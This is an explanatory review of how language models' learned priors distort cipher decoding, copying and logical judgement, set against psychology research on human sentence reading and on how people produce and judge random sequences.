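In these experiments, prompts led the models to reason step by step. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train o1, released as a preview in September 2024, to solve problems through a chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview several of the tasks from their earlier work. They could see how many tokens its chain of thought used, but not the text.

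On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable, while GPT-4's ranged from 13% to 51%. o1-preview was far more accurate throughout, but the gap between its best and worst scores did not shrink: it was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. Output probability also affected o1-preview's accuracy in Pig Latin, article swapping and word reversal. On all four tasks, it tended to use more thinking tokens when the answer was improbable.

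Task frequency mattered much less than before. The researchers compared common and rare versions of five tasks, such as making acronyms from the first or the second letters of words, and o1-preview scored about the same on both versions of each. It was so accurate, however, that these tests had little room to show a difference. They therefore made two of the tasks harder:

- For sorting, they used lists in which every word began with "i", so that the model had to compare later letters. It then did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.
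- For ciphers, they varied the probability of the hidden sentence. Rot-13 and rot-12 were equally easy when the sentence was probable, but with less probable sentences o1-preview did better on rot-13.

On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but it needed far more tokens for the rare version. The same was true of ciphers, though not of the other three pairs. A model that can spend longer on difficult items may make up for a task's unfamiliarity by using more tokens, in which case accuracy alone would not show the difference.

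McCoy and colleagues propose two ways in which the prior could still influence such a model. First, it could affect each step the model writes, as it affects any other text. GPT-4's tendency to turn decoded letters into a real word is an example. Second, it could affect how the model chooses between several lines of reasoning. The model may choose a line that ends in a sensible sentence over one that ends in gibberish because the sentence looks more plausible, even when the gibberish is correct.

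The visible reasoning of two other models gives some support to the idea that plausibility affects the choice of answer. When Musawi and Lu had the open model QwQ-32B decode invented words, its reasoning repeatedly treated the results as possible errors because they were not English. It often ran out of tokens before giving an answer, and it got none right. DeepSeek-R1, which they tested on one such problem in February 2025, reasoned similarly but eventually gave the correct answer after a long chain of thought. This kind of reasoning could explain why o1-preview used more tokens when the answer was improbable.

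The doubts are reasonable in ordinary use, since most people who encode a message start with one that makes sense. Gibberish usually means something has gone wrong, and checking it would catch many real mistakes. The doubts cause trouble mainly in tests that use nonsense on purpose, or with passwords, names and codes, where the odd-looking answer may well be right.

Not every error by a reasoning model fits this explanation. R1 failed in all five attempts to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" as "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, although it could get the intermediate steps right. Most of its errors swapped two neighbouring letters. Both the right and the wrong answers are gibberish, so a preference for sensible English explains little here.

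### Cipher tests since 2025

Later benchmarks mostly measure how well models break ciphers in general, and few separate probable answers from improbable ones. The most relevant is *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025). It uses 262 short texts of the kind people might want to encrypt, such as a sentence with a name and a passport number, encoded with nine ciphers. The models had to work out each cipher's rule from three examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 45%, followed by o1 with 41% and DeepSeek-R1 with 26%.

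The models often replaced a word with a synonym, which usually has quite different letters, so misreading a letter or two could not explain the error. They seem to have decoded part of the text and guessed the rest from its meaning. To see how much they relied on guessing, Li and colleagues took the 40 most predictable texts, as measured by a small Llama model, and added noise to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59% to 25%, and the score of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 24% to 6%.

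The account based on priors predicts those drops, but noise can also make a text harder in other ways, such as by increasing the number of tokens. The overall scores are also weak evidence about the prior, because much of the difficulty lay in finding the rule. When the prompt named the cipher, R1's score rose by 32 points and o1-mini's by 14, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by only 5.

No known study has repeated the o1-preview comparison on a newer reasoning model. Output probability still had a large effect on o1-preview, but the size of that effect in the models of 2026 is unknown. The effect of task frequency was already limited to harder items by 2024.

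Newer models can decode ordinary messages. In April 2026, the programmer Al Sweigart gave several of them a rot-13 sentence that asked the reader to call him Christopher. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) reports that systems from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all did so. The DeepSeek model listed the letters of a long word, proposed "UNDERSTAND" with a question mark, and then checked it against the letters. This is a sensible way to use a prior as long as the check can overrule the guess, but a sentence this ordinary can't show whether it would.

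Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) examined the prior more directly, using a different task. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, they showed three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string gives no evidence for any shift, so a model with no prior preference would assign the same probability to all 26 options, including no shift. All three models gave some shifts clearly higher probability than others. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 put much of its probability on a single shift, which the researchers link to the traditional Caesar cipher's shift of 3. None of the models had reasoning training, and the experiment did not measure how well they decoded.

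Expectations about language can dominate in the same way. In *Rashid* (2026), a model had to break an unknown substitution cipher, in which each letter stands for another with no fixed shift. The model consistently guessed English when the hidden language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, although it often recognised Polish.

Reasoning training may also have changed which tasks count as rare. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train models on generated puzzles whose answers a program can check. The puzzles include Caesar ciphers, letter counting, word sorting and reversing a sequence of words, which resemble the tasks that revealed GPT-4's weaknesses. If commercial developers use similar puzzles, a current model may have practised far more shift ciphers than web pages contain, and the frequency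 of rot-12 in C4 would no longer indicate how familiar the model is with it. Such practice could also weaken the effect of output probability if the puzzles had nonsense answers often enough to teach the model that an odd result can be correct.

### Letting the model run code

A program that shifts letters works equally well on "mariner" and "xcbrouw". McCoy and colleagues therefore suggested that a system could avoid the problem by including components that don't make probabilistic judgements, such as a module that executes Python.

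GPT-4o's results show how much running code could help. Musawi and Lu asked it to write a Python function for the cipher and then give the answer, without any tool for running the code. When they ran the functions themselves, every one produced the correct output for both English and invented words, at every shift. GPT-4o could not reliably apply the method itself. Its answers were no more accurate than with the other prompts, and they were still more accurate for English than for invented words.

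This difference fits the prior account. Code for a Caesar cipher is a standard programming exercise, so the function is very probable text even when the decoded message is not. When the function is run to decode the message, the model has to produce only the code. This would help less with an unusual rule, because the program itself would be unfamiliar.

Models that work as agents now write and run code for much harder problems. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, the source code of real encryption schemes and other cryptographic designs. The models had to write a script that broke each design when run against a fresh secret. Of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, each model broke between 32 and 42. Two models also found a new way to recover the full 128-bit key of the scheme SpoC.

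Any particular random 128-bit key has a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸, which is about as low as a text of its length can have. But the script computes the key, so the model never has to predict it token by token. Fluri and colleagues' results show that a model can solve problems with highly improbable answers when a program produces the answer. They did not compare probable and improbable answers, so their results don't show that these models have lost the bias.

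A model with a code tool still has to copy the coded message into the program and the result into its reply. Prabhakar and colleagues found that strong models rarely miscopied text from the prompt, which suggests that copying the message into the program is fairly safe. Errors are more likely in the reply, since GPT-4 changed nonsense strings even after writing all their letters correctly. No known study has measured how often current models alter an odd-looking result when they report it.

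## The pull toward familiar wording in people and in models

When GPT-4 decoded a message wrongly, its answer was often still good English, and in many cases it was more ordinary than the correct answer. *Embers of Autoregression* describes several forms of these errors, some of which resemble mistakes that people make.

### What GPT-4 wrote instead

McCoy and colleagues wanted to predict which wrong answer a model would give, as well as how often it would fail. They changed one word in each of their news sentences to an unlikely word that still fitted the grammar. The new word could be made from the old one by adding, removing or replacing at most two letters. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In rot-13, "own" is "bja" and "owl" is "bjy", so the two encoded sentences differ by a single letter.

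GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both wrote the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one, even when the researchers checked only the changed word. GPT-4 turned "otters" into "others", "chanted" into "changed" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". It sometimes kept the unusual wording. It correctly decoded a sentence that began "That's our way of thanking", where "thinking" would be more usual, and it kept the odd phrase "our mail challenge" in a sentence where it got another word wrong.

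This is stronger evidence for the prior than low accuracy alone. A model that misread one letter of "owl" at random could produce any of 75 strings, and only one of them is "own".

GPT-4's answers were on average 3.4 edits from the correct sentence in rot-13, a common cipher, and 68.4 edits in rot-10, a rare one. The rot-10 answers were often well-known sayings. A sentence about working with others came out as a motivational quotation that ends "Excellence, then, is not an act, but a habit". Another answer began with the quick brown fox jumping over the lazy dog, and a sentence about a university professor became the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". If GPT-4 got almost no evidence from the letters, its answers would have depended almost entirely on the prior. Famous quotations have a high prior for their length because people repeat them word for word.

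Another kind of error came from the instructions. In rot-2, the sentence "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" became "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". Elsewhere "a city council" became "a code breaker". The prompt had just discussed ciphers and decoding, which makes related words more likely in the text that follows. A general preference for common words would not produce "decryption", which is much rarer than "decision". GPT-4 favored words that were probable given the prompt, including the parts that were irrelevant to the answer.

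### How people read implausible sentences

One psychological theory of human comprehension, the noisy-channel account, uses the same form of Bayes' rule. Speakers make slips and listeners mishear, so the words a listener hears may differ from those the speaker intended. In this theory, the listener combines what people are likely to say (the prior) with the errors they are likely to make.

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi tested this with written sentences in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (2013). A participant might read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and then answer whether the daughter received something or someone. The sentence literally means that the candle received the daughter, so the answer should be no. A participant who answered yes had read it as the more plausible "The mother gave the candle to the daughter".

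When the sentence was plausible, participants gave the literal answer more than 90% of the time, according to Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese*. With implausible sentences, the answer depended on how many words a reader would have to add or remove to make sense of them. Gibson (2016), in *Language processing over a noisy channel*, a talk on this research, gave these rates:

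| Implausible sentences | Literal answers |
|---|---|
| Two changes needed ("The ball kicked the girl") | 93.4% |
| One change needed, all sentences | 56.1% |
| One word seems to be missing ("The mother gave the candle the daughter") | 46.0% |
| One word seems to be extra ("The mother gave the daughter to the candle") | 66.1% |
| One change needed, with errors in many of the other sentences | 42.7% |
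| One change needed, with more implausible sentences in the experiment | 72.6% |

Readers were more willing to assume that a writer had left out a word than that the writer had added one. This makes sense if they are estimating how likely each error is. A writer can drop only one of the few words in the sentence but could add any word in the language, so any particular addition is less likely.

The last two rows show that participants adjusted their reading to the other sentences in the experiment. In one version, half of the 60 filler sentences had a missing, extra or misplaced word. Participants then trusted the wording less and gave fewer literal answers. Another version raised the share of implausible sentences from 10 in 80 to 50 in 160. Participants then had more reason to think the writer meant such things, and took them literally more often.

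Zhan and colleagues describe a later study by Poppels and Levy that used sentences like "The package fell from the floor to the table". Repairing this sentence only by adding and removing words takes four changes, yet readers often took it to mean that the package fell to the floor, so they must also allow for swapped words. Zhan and colleagues found broadly similar results in Mandarin, with both written and spoken sentences.

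Readers' corrections also seem to match the errors that speakers make. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* argues this from sentences with faulty agreement, such as "The gift for the children are under the bed." That sentence could be a slip for any of four grammatical ones, depending on whether the writer meant one gift or several and one child or several.

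Readers may misunderstand the sentence itself, or they may understand it and then make the error while answering the question. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes this as unresolved. There is some evidence about when GPT-4 makes its errors. In rot-4, it often wrote the letters of a nonsense word correctly and changed them only when it put the word together.

The human readers also had a different task. They were asked what happened to the daughter, and a writer who produces that sentence has most likely left out a "to", so the plausible reading is a good guess about what the writer meant. Someone who asks for a decoded message, by contrast, usually wants the exact text. McCoy and colleagues accept that the same tendency can be useful in a model, such as when it corrects a typo.

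### Familiar phrases against instructions

A cipher makes the text hard to read, so the prior can influence the output more. In other tests, the instruction is in plain English and models still favor familiar wording. Several of these tests came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

In one winning task, Memo Trap, the model must complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". The test compares the probabilities the model gives to "heavy" and to the usual ending, "fonder". *Inverse Scaling* reports that accuracy fell steadily with size in most model families. GPT-4 scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and below every GPT-3 model. Crowd workers agreed with the intended answer on every example they checked.

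*Inverse Scaling* attributes the trend to larger models relying more on their training when it conflicts with the prompt. Part of the trend may also reflect what small models don't know, since a model that has never learned the proverb has no reason to prefer "fonder". The task is flawed too, because a model could begin with the usual word and still end a longer quote with "heavy".

Another winner, Resisting Correction, tests whether a model can repeat sentences exactly. One sentence says that larger models "will follow prios over directions", which misspells "priors". Larger models corrected the error more often than small ones, which usually copied it. The trend was stronger in two families of models that developers had trained further on human ratings of their output. Such training may therefore strengthen the habit, perhaps because raters prefer text without typos.

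The examples in the Resisting Correction prompt were all ordinary sentences, so they could not show the model that an error should stay in. Examples that keep an error might help. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that adding one demonstration to the prompt removed the downward trend on every prize task it examined. Results were either flat or recovered in the largest models. Human readers similarly took odd sentences more literally after seeing more of them, although the demonstration may also have made the task clearer to the models.

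Performance on six of the eleven winning tasks recovered in large enough models, even without demonstrations. The contest also selected for tasks on which larger models did worse, so its results don't show how often larger models do worse in general.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) is the nearest test of newer models. It ran nine of the prize tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, with prompts that varied how long the models reasoned. Accuracy mostly stayed flat or rose slightly with longer reasoning. Longer reasoning therefore did not make the models more likely to fall back on familiar text, but this doesn't show that they had overcome the problem, because accuracy can stay flat at a low level. There seem to be no published Memo Trap results for models released in 2026.

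### Believable conclusions and logical rules

Familiarity can also influence judgements of logic. Most people see that this argument is invalid: all students read, some people who read are professors, therefore some students are professors. But if "are professors" becomes "also write essays", people often accept the argument, although its form is the same. Psychologists call this a content effect. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

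Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote three kinds of new problems for *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* and gave them to both people and models. The models in the revised paper are DeepMind's Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

The easiest task required simple inferences from premises that might be false, such as "If puddles are bigger than seas". People and models both did well, and neither were significantly less accurate when the premise was false.

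Arguments like the one about students produced a large effect. People and all the models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed, and both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. Logic affected the judgments of people and three of the five models more when the conclusion was not believable. Even within a single type of problem, the same ones tended to be hard for people and models.

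The hardest problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. You have to choose the cards that could prove the rule false. The right choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show drinks and ages.

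In the new experiment, people did not do significantly better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15% of them did, and only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate, but they also did better on realistic rules. The models made somewhat different mistakes from people. People more often chose the two cards named in the rule, while models more often chose an irrelevant card such as F. This difference depended partly on how the researchers scored the models' answers, and one method made some models' errors look more human.

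Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on these biases. The instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 2 behaved much like its base model. This is evidence against the post-training account of content effects, although Resisting Correction gave that account some support for copying. Larger models were more accurate overall but did not necessarily have smaller content effects.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias. The models may have copied faulty reasoning from the people who wrote their training text. Or the bias may help them predict text, since most of what people write is believable. It may similarly help people reason about everyday situations. The experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations because both would produce the same answers.

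Another task from the Inverse Scaling Prize uses a form of argument that people often get wrong. It states that if John has a pet then he has a dog, and that he doesn't have a dog, then asks whether it follows that he has no pet. The correct answer is yes. Smaller models were close to 100% correct and most larger ones close to 0%, while GPT-4 was again nearly perfect. However, the correct answer to every question in the test was "Yes", so a model that always gave the same answer would score either 0% or 100% without reasoning.

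Newer research still finds content effects. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews experiments from 2024 and 2025. In one, models tended to choose plausible conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. Another found similar effects across a wider range of logical rules. No comparable test of the leading models of 2026 has appeared yet.

### Common sequences during training

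Some of this pull toward familiar text may come from simple statistics that models learn early in training. An n-gram model predicts a word from how often it follows the words just before it. A unigram model uses only the word's overall frequency, a bigram model uses one preceding word, and a 5-gram model uses four. Memo Trap shows what goes wrong when a prediction relies too heavily on such counts. A 5-gram model would predict "fonder" from the last four words of the prompt, "makes the heart grow", so the instruction would not affect its prediction.

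In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) measured how closely language models follow these counts as they train. They examined 1,418 snapshots of base models that ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and covered three kinds of architecture. The test words came from web sentences that were not in the models' training data.

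In all the models, log probabilities first came to resemble word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. As they came to resemble the probabilities of longer sequences, they resembled those of shorter ones less, and this shift was greater in larger models.

The researchers then tried to predict each model's log probabilities from three quantities:

- how common the word is
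- its 5-gram probability
- how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it

At their best, these explained 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. After the first few training steps, they always explained at least half.

Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts would suggest. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models overweight word frequency. Part of the gap could come from the counts, though. Most five-word sequences are rare, so their estimated probabilities are rough, and even an ideal predictor would benefit from using word frequency.

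Similarity of meaning mattered even after the researchers controlled for the other two factors. This could help explain why GPT-4 wrote "decryption" after a prompt about ciphers. In an earlier experiment they describe, putting the word "airplane" before "I want to become a" made the model BERT more likely to fill the gap with "pilot".

The largest model in this study had 12 billion parameters, and none of the models were instruction-tuned. On a poster about the study, Michaelov and colleagues say that models trained on much more data still predict common sequences and related words too often. They leave open whether this kind of analysis could predict how prone a particular model is to such errors.

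Reading times suggest that people also rely on short, familiar sequences, at least when they read quickly. Readers spend longer on words they don't expect, so researchers can test how well a model's probabilities match reading times. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) cites earlier results from Pythia, one of the model families that Michaelov and colleagues studied. The match improved until step 1,000 of training, after about 2 billion tokens, and then got worse. The models' predictions most resembled bigram and trigram counts around then.

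The proposed reason is that a reader's first look at a word usually lasts less than 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time for slower processing. With further training, a model gets better at predicting what people write but worse at predicting how long they take to read it.

### People and the same ciphers

Nobody appears to have given people the cipher problems that GPT-4 failed. McCoy and colleagues did not, and they say that firm claims about how models differ from people would require testing both on the same items.

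They expect people to depend less than models do on how common a task is. Someone with pen and paper can write the alphabet with a shifted copy beneath it. Rot-12 and rot-13 then differ only in where the second line starts, and each letter takes one look-up. The person may make occasional mistakes, but has no reason to make more in rot-12. GPT-4, however, did far better on rot-13.

That comparison is unfair in one way, because GPT-4 had to answer immediately, and few people could decode a whole sentence in their heads with either cipher. The later experiment, in which GPT-4 wrote out each letter, is a fairer comparison, and even there its accuracy jumped at rot-13.

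People also seem to change less of a text than GPT-4 does when they mistake it for something more familiar. In the reading experiments, participants rarely adopted a plausible meaning if it required two changes of wording, whereas GPT-4 sometimes replaced an entire message with a quotation. But the participants could see every word, while GPT-4 could hardly read the rot-10 text. Misheard song lyrics may be a better human parallel. In Gibson's example, some listeners hear Jimi Hendrix's line "Excuse me while I kiss the sky" as "kiss this guy", which still sounds much like the real words. Someone who could make out nothing would probably say so before offering a line from *Hamlet*, but GPT-4's prompt asked only for the original text.

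The choice of tests affects how human a model looks. Psychologists designed the Wason task and the arguments with believable conclusions around mistakes that people make, so a model that fails on them will tend to look human. McCoy and colleagues based their tests on how models are trained, and they found failures that people may not share, such as the gap between rot-12 and rot-13.

They do expect people to make one of the same mistakes. They think a person decoding the sentence about the bridge might well write "own" where the letters spell "owl". They base this on the experiment with the mother and the candle, in which participants read ordinary English without decoding anything.

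## How people produce random sequences, and why they fail

Psychologists have been asking people to invent random sequences since the early 1950s, and their results offer a baseline for judging the coin flips that language models write. *The perception of randomness*, a 1991 review by Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar, reports that people switch between outcomes too often when they invent a sequence. They also see streaks in truly random sequences and expect more switching than there is. In a 2002 review, Nickerson similarly concluded that people find it hard both to produce random sets and to recognise them.

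### How far people are from chance

The usual measure is the alternation rate, the share of neighbouring pairs of flips that differ. In HTTHTHHT, five of the seven pairs differ, a rate of 71%, compared with an average of 50% for a fair coin.

*Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997) collected seven studies in which people produced sequences or two-colour grids. The average alternation rates ranged from 56% to 63%, and most were within two percentage points of 60%. These are group averages, and a minority of people repeat too often instead.

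Switching 60% of the time instead of 50% makes long runs much rarer. About 77% of 20-flip sequences from a fair coin contain a run of four or more, compared with about 54% of sequences from someone who switches 60% of the time and is otherwise random.

The largest of the coin-flip experiments here found a smaller bias. In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017), 537 people recruited online each wrote 50 strings of eight flips, and another 101 wrote 25 each. They had 30 seconds per string, which discouraged them from flipping a real coin. The instructions said they would be paid only if a computer could not confidently identify their strings as human. The researchers removed everyone who had written the same string more than five times, which left 471 people and 21,975 strings.

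These people switched 52.68% of the time. They wrote too few long runs and too few strings with very unequal numbers of heads and tails. The payment rule may explain why they came closer to chance than people in the older studies, since Falk and Konold mention earlier studies in which more motivating instructions had that effect. How a language model compares with people therefore depends on the study used, since a model that switches 55% of the time is closer to chance than the people in the older studies but further from it than those in the newer one.

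People's next choice also depended on more than the last flip. After tails, heads, tails, they wrote heads 60% of the time. After three tails in a row, they wrote heads 52% of the time, so they continued an alternating pattern more often than they broke a streak. An older experiment by Rapoport and Budescu found the reverse, with corresponding figures of 59% and 70%.

Kleinberg and colleagues measured how predictable the strings were by forecasting the eighth flip from the first seven. Always giving heads a probability of 0.5 produces a mean squared error of 0.25. The best possible forecast, based on a table of how often people wrote each string, had an error of 0.243, about what you would get if you knew that one side had a 58% chance on each flip. Existing psychological models had an error of 0.249, which is only about 15% of the possible improvement.

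Human sequences are easier to tell from random ones when they are made of digits. Angelike and Musch (2025), in *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, analysed sequences from 830 people who each clicked 200 digits from 1 to 9, one every 1.5 seconds. A random sequence of that length averages about 22 immediate repetitions, but people make very few. They also cycle through the digits too quickly, preferring those they have not used for a while.

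Angelike and Musch gave each digit i a probability of this form:

p(i) = exp(ε·r(i) + δ·d(i) + β·g(i)) / Σ exp(ε·r(j) + δ·d(j) + β·g(j))

Here r(i) is 1 if the digit would repeat the last one and 0 otherwise, d(i) is its distance from the last one, and g(i) is how long ago the person last used it. A negative ε means the person avoids repetitions, and a positive β means the person cycles. If all three parameters are zero, every digit is equally likely. The fitted model correctly predicted the next digit 26.48% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance and 14.09% for an earlier model that used only the last digit.

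### The first flip

When people make up a sequence of coin flips, even the first flip is biased. In *Heads or Tails?*, Bar-Hillel, Peer and Acquisti (2014) found that about 80% of people in several existing data sets started with heads. They first attributed this to the fact that people nearly always say "heads or tails" in that order.

In The New Republic's *The Science of Explaining Heads or Tails*, researchers describe their own experiments on how people predict coin tosses. In one, 79% of 175 people predicted heads for the first of ten tosses, and a bonus for correct guesses made no difference. In another, with 248 people, 87% began with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first, but 69% began with tails when the instructions mentioned tails first. When the researchers described a coin with one purple and one orange side, 80% to 92% of people began with whichever colour they had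 heard first.

Bar-Hillel and colleagues call this a reachability bias, meaning that people favour the option that is easier to reach, usually the first offered. The conventional order, "heads or tails", still has some influence, since 82% said heads when the instructions named neither side.

The figure for the tails-first wording differs between sources. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, by Van Koevering and Kleinberg, uses these experiments as a baseline for language models and reports that 67% of people still begin with heads. The New Republic reports that 69% begin with tails, which would leave only 31% for heads. Bar-Hillel and colleagues call the bias "reversible" in their summary, a description that fits 31% much better than 67%.

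### Prototypes, memory and encoding

The best-known explanation for over-alternation comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They proposed that people compare a sequence with their idea of what chance looks like, which is about equal numbers of heads and tails in an irregular order. People expect even short stretches to look like this, although a fair coin balances out only roughly and over many flips. A run of five heads seems wrong to them because it has no tails.

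Falk and Konold find this convincing as a description but weak as a theory, because it doesn't specify how short the stretches are or how closely each must match the prototype. It also extends poorly to other tasks. For example, Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, in *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, point out that it is unclear how 7 could be representative of a random choice between 0 and 9.

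Kareev's account uses a limit on short-term memory to explain how long a stretch of flips people try to balance. It holds that people try to produce equal numbers of heads and tails but can keep only the last few flips in mind. The shorter the stretch they balance, the more often they have to switch. If you arrange three heads and three tails at random, neighbouring flips differ 60% of the time on average. The figure is 67% with two of each and 53% with ten of each. Balancing about six flips at a time would produce roughly the switching rate that most studies found.

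Hahn and Warren offer another memory account, based on the chance sequences that people see. People see only a limited number of coin flips at a time. Among 20 fair flips, HHHT appears at least once 75% of the time and HHHH only 48% of the time. Both appear equally often on average, but appearances of HHHH cluster because they can overlap, as when a run of five heads contains two of them. So someone who has seen many short series may be right to remember HHHH as rarer, even though any particular four flips are equally likely to produce either sequence.

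Falk and Konold propose that people judge how random a sequence is by trying to encode it, and that it seems random when they fail. Eight heads in a row and "heads, tails, four times" are easy to summarise, but HTTHTHHT has no obvious short description. Their explanation is a psychological version of a mathematical definition of randomness, in which a sequence is random if no computer program much shorter than the sequence can produce it.

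In a test of this idea, ten people memorised sequences of 21 symbols with different alternation rates. The sequences took longest to learn when the rate was 70%, well above the 50% at which neighbouring symbols carry the most information. Memorisation times correlated at 0.89 with other people's judgements of how random the sequences were, while an objective measure of the randomness of neighbouring pairs correlated at only 0.54 with those judgements. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people find excessive switching harder to use as a shortcut for memorising than excessive repetition.

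### When a fair coin is the better explanation

Bayesian diagnosticity starts from the question that people may really be answering. Griffiths and Tenenbaum, in *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness*, argue that people who judge a sequence are working out what kind of process made it. They define the randomness of a sequence x as:

random(x) = log2 [P(x | random process) / P(x | regular process)]

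A score of 1 means that the random process is twice as likely as the regular process to produce the sequence, and a score of −1 means the reverse. A fair coin produces every eight-flip sequence with the same probability, 1/256, so their scores differ only because the regular process is more likely to produce some sequences than others.

Suppose the regular process starts with either side at random and then repeats the previous flip 90% of the time. It produces HHHHHHHH with probability 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or 0.239. The score is log2 of (1/256)/0.239, or about −5.9, so this process is about 61 times as likely as a fair coin to produce eight heads. HTTHTHHT has two repeats and five switches, so the process produces it with probability 0.5 × 0.9² × 0.1⁵, or about 0.000004. Its score is +9.9, which is strong evidence for a fair coin.

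This gives the wrong result for HTHTHTHT. The sequence switches seven times, which the repeating process would almost never do, so it scores +16.3 and looks more random than any irregular sequence. People see an obvious pattern in it. The comparison needs a second regular process, one that switches 90% of the time. If the two regular processes are equally common, the scores become:

| Sequence | Against the repeating process only | Against both processes |
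|---|---|---|
| HHHHHHHH | −5.9 | −4.9 |
| HTHTHTHT | +16.3 | −4.9 |
| HTTHTHHT | +9.9 | +1.4 |

Now the two patterned sequences are equally strong evidence against the coin, and only the irregular one is evidence for it. The model still doesn't explain why people prefer a little too much switching, because it treats repetition and alternation alike. But if people expect repetition to be nine times as common as alternation, the highest-scoring eight-flip sequences have four switches out of a possible seven, or 57%. Under that assumption, a repeating process is the more likely explanation of any regularity, so the sequences that look most random switch slightly more often than chance.

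The model that Griffiths and colleagues use works similarly, but its regular process can switch between repeating one side and alternating partway through a sequence. The model gives longer patterns lower probability, so alternation, which needs two symbols, is less likely than a run of one. Its scores correlated at 0.99 with the average ratings that 97 people gave to ten sequences in one of Falk and Konold's experiments. Falk and Konold's own measure, which counts one point for each run and two for each alternating stretch, correlated at 0.93. With only ten sequences and two adjustable parameters, the model's near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

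*Why Are People Bad At Randomness* (2013) argues that randomness is hard to recognise partly because of the mathematics of the task, so even someone who makes the right comparison may struggle. For example, suppose a person has to tell a fair coin from a process that switches between heads and tails 60% of the time. Twenty flips of the coin provide on average only about 0.56 bits of evidence, or odds of about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the coin. To be confident of the difference, the person would need to see far more flips than most experiments show.

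In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) compared all these accounts on new data, using an AI system they built to design psychology experiments, recruit participants online and revise its theories based on the results. In nine experiments with 40 people each, participants chose which of two sequences looked more random. Among four models adapted from the literature, the diagnosticity model explained 56% of the variation in average choices, the prototype model 51%, and the memory-window and encoding models about 31% each. The system's best new model, a refined version of the prototype model, explained 66%. The researchers had simplified the four earlier models, which may partly explain the low scores for memory and encoding.

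### Judging and producing

The people in those nine experiments all judged sequences. Someone might recognise random sequences accurately and still be unable to produce them, just as many people can recognise a scene they could not draw. Falk and Konold therefore regard judgement as the better guide to what people think randomness is.

Producing random sequences and judging randomness seem to be connected. People judge sequences with an alternation rate of about 60% as the most random, which is close to the rate they produce. In one study that Falk and Konold describe, people classified strings written by other people as random more often than they did truly random strings. But researchers disagree about whether the same individuals show the same bias in both tasks.

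Limited memory can affect which patterns people notice, though it is a poor explanation of their judgements when they can see the whole sequence. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had 40 students sort 128 eight-flip sequences into random and non-random. Half saw each sequence all at once, and the others saw one flip at a time. Letting a model detect mirror symmetry, as in THTHHTHT, improved its fit to the first group's judgements but made no significant difference for the second group. Letting it detect exact duplication, as in HHHTHHHT, improved the fit for both. To notice symmetry, a person has to match the later flips against the earlier ones in reverse order, which is harder once the earlier flips have disappeared.

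Boredom, wandering attention and habits of movement also make it hard to produce a random sequence. On one account, people avoid repeating themselves because they are suppressing an urge to repeat that would be unwelcome in ordinary speech. The role of memory is less clear. Some researchers blame its short span, while others think people would do better if they forgot what they had just said. Both could be right, since people could correct for all their earlier choices if they remembered them perfectly, or start afresh each time if they remembered none.

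Experiments disagree on whether mental load makes sequences more or less random. Falk and Konold cite work by Wagenaar in which distraction made them more random, while *Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation* cites evidence that load makes them less random. That paper predicted that people told to choose irregularly would do badly, because they would have to monitor their earlier choices. Instead, that instruction and the instruction to imagine tossing a coin produced the most random sequences.

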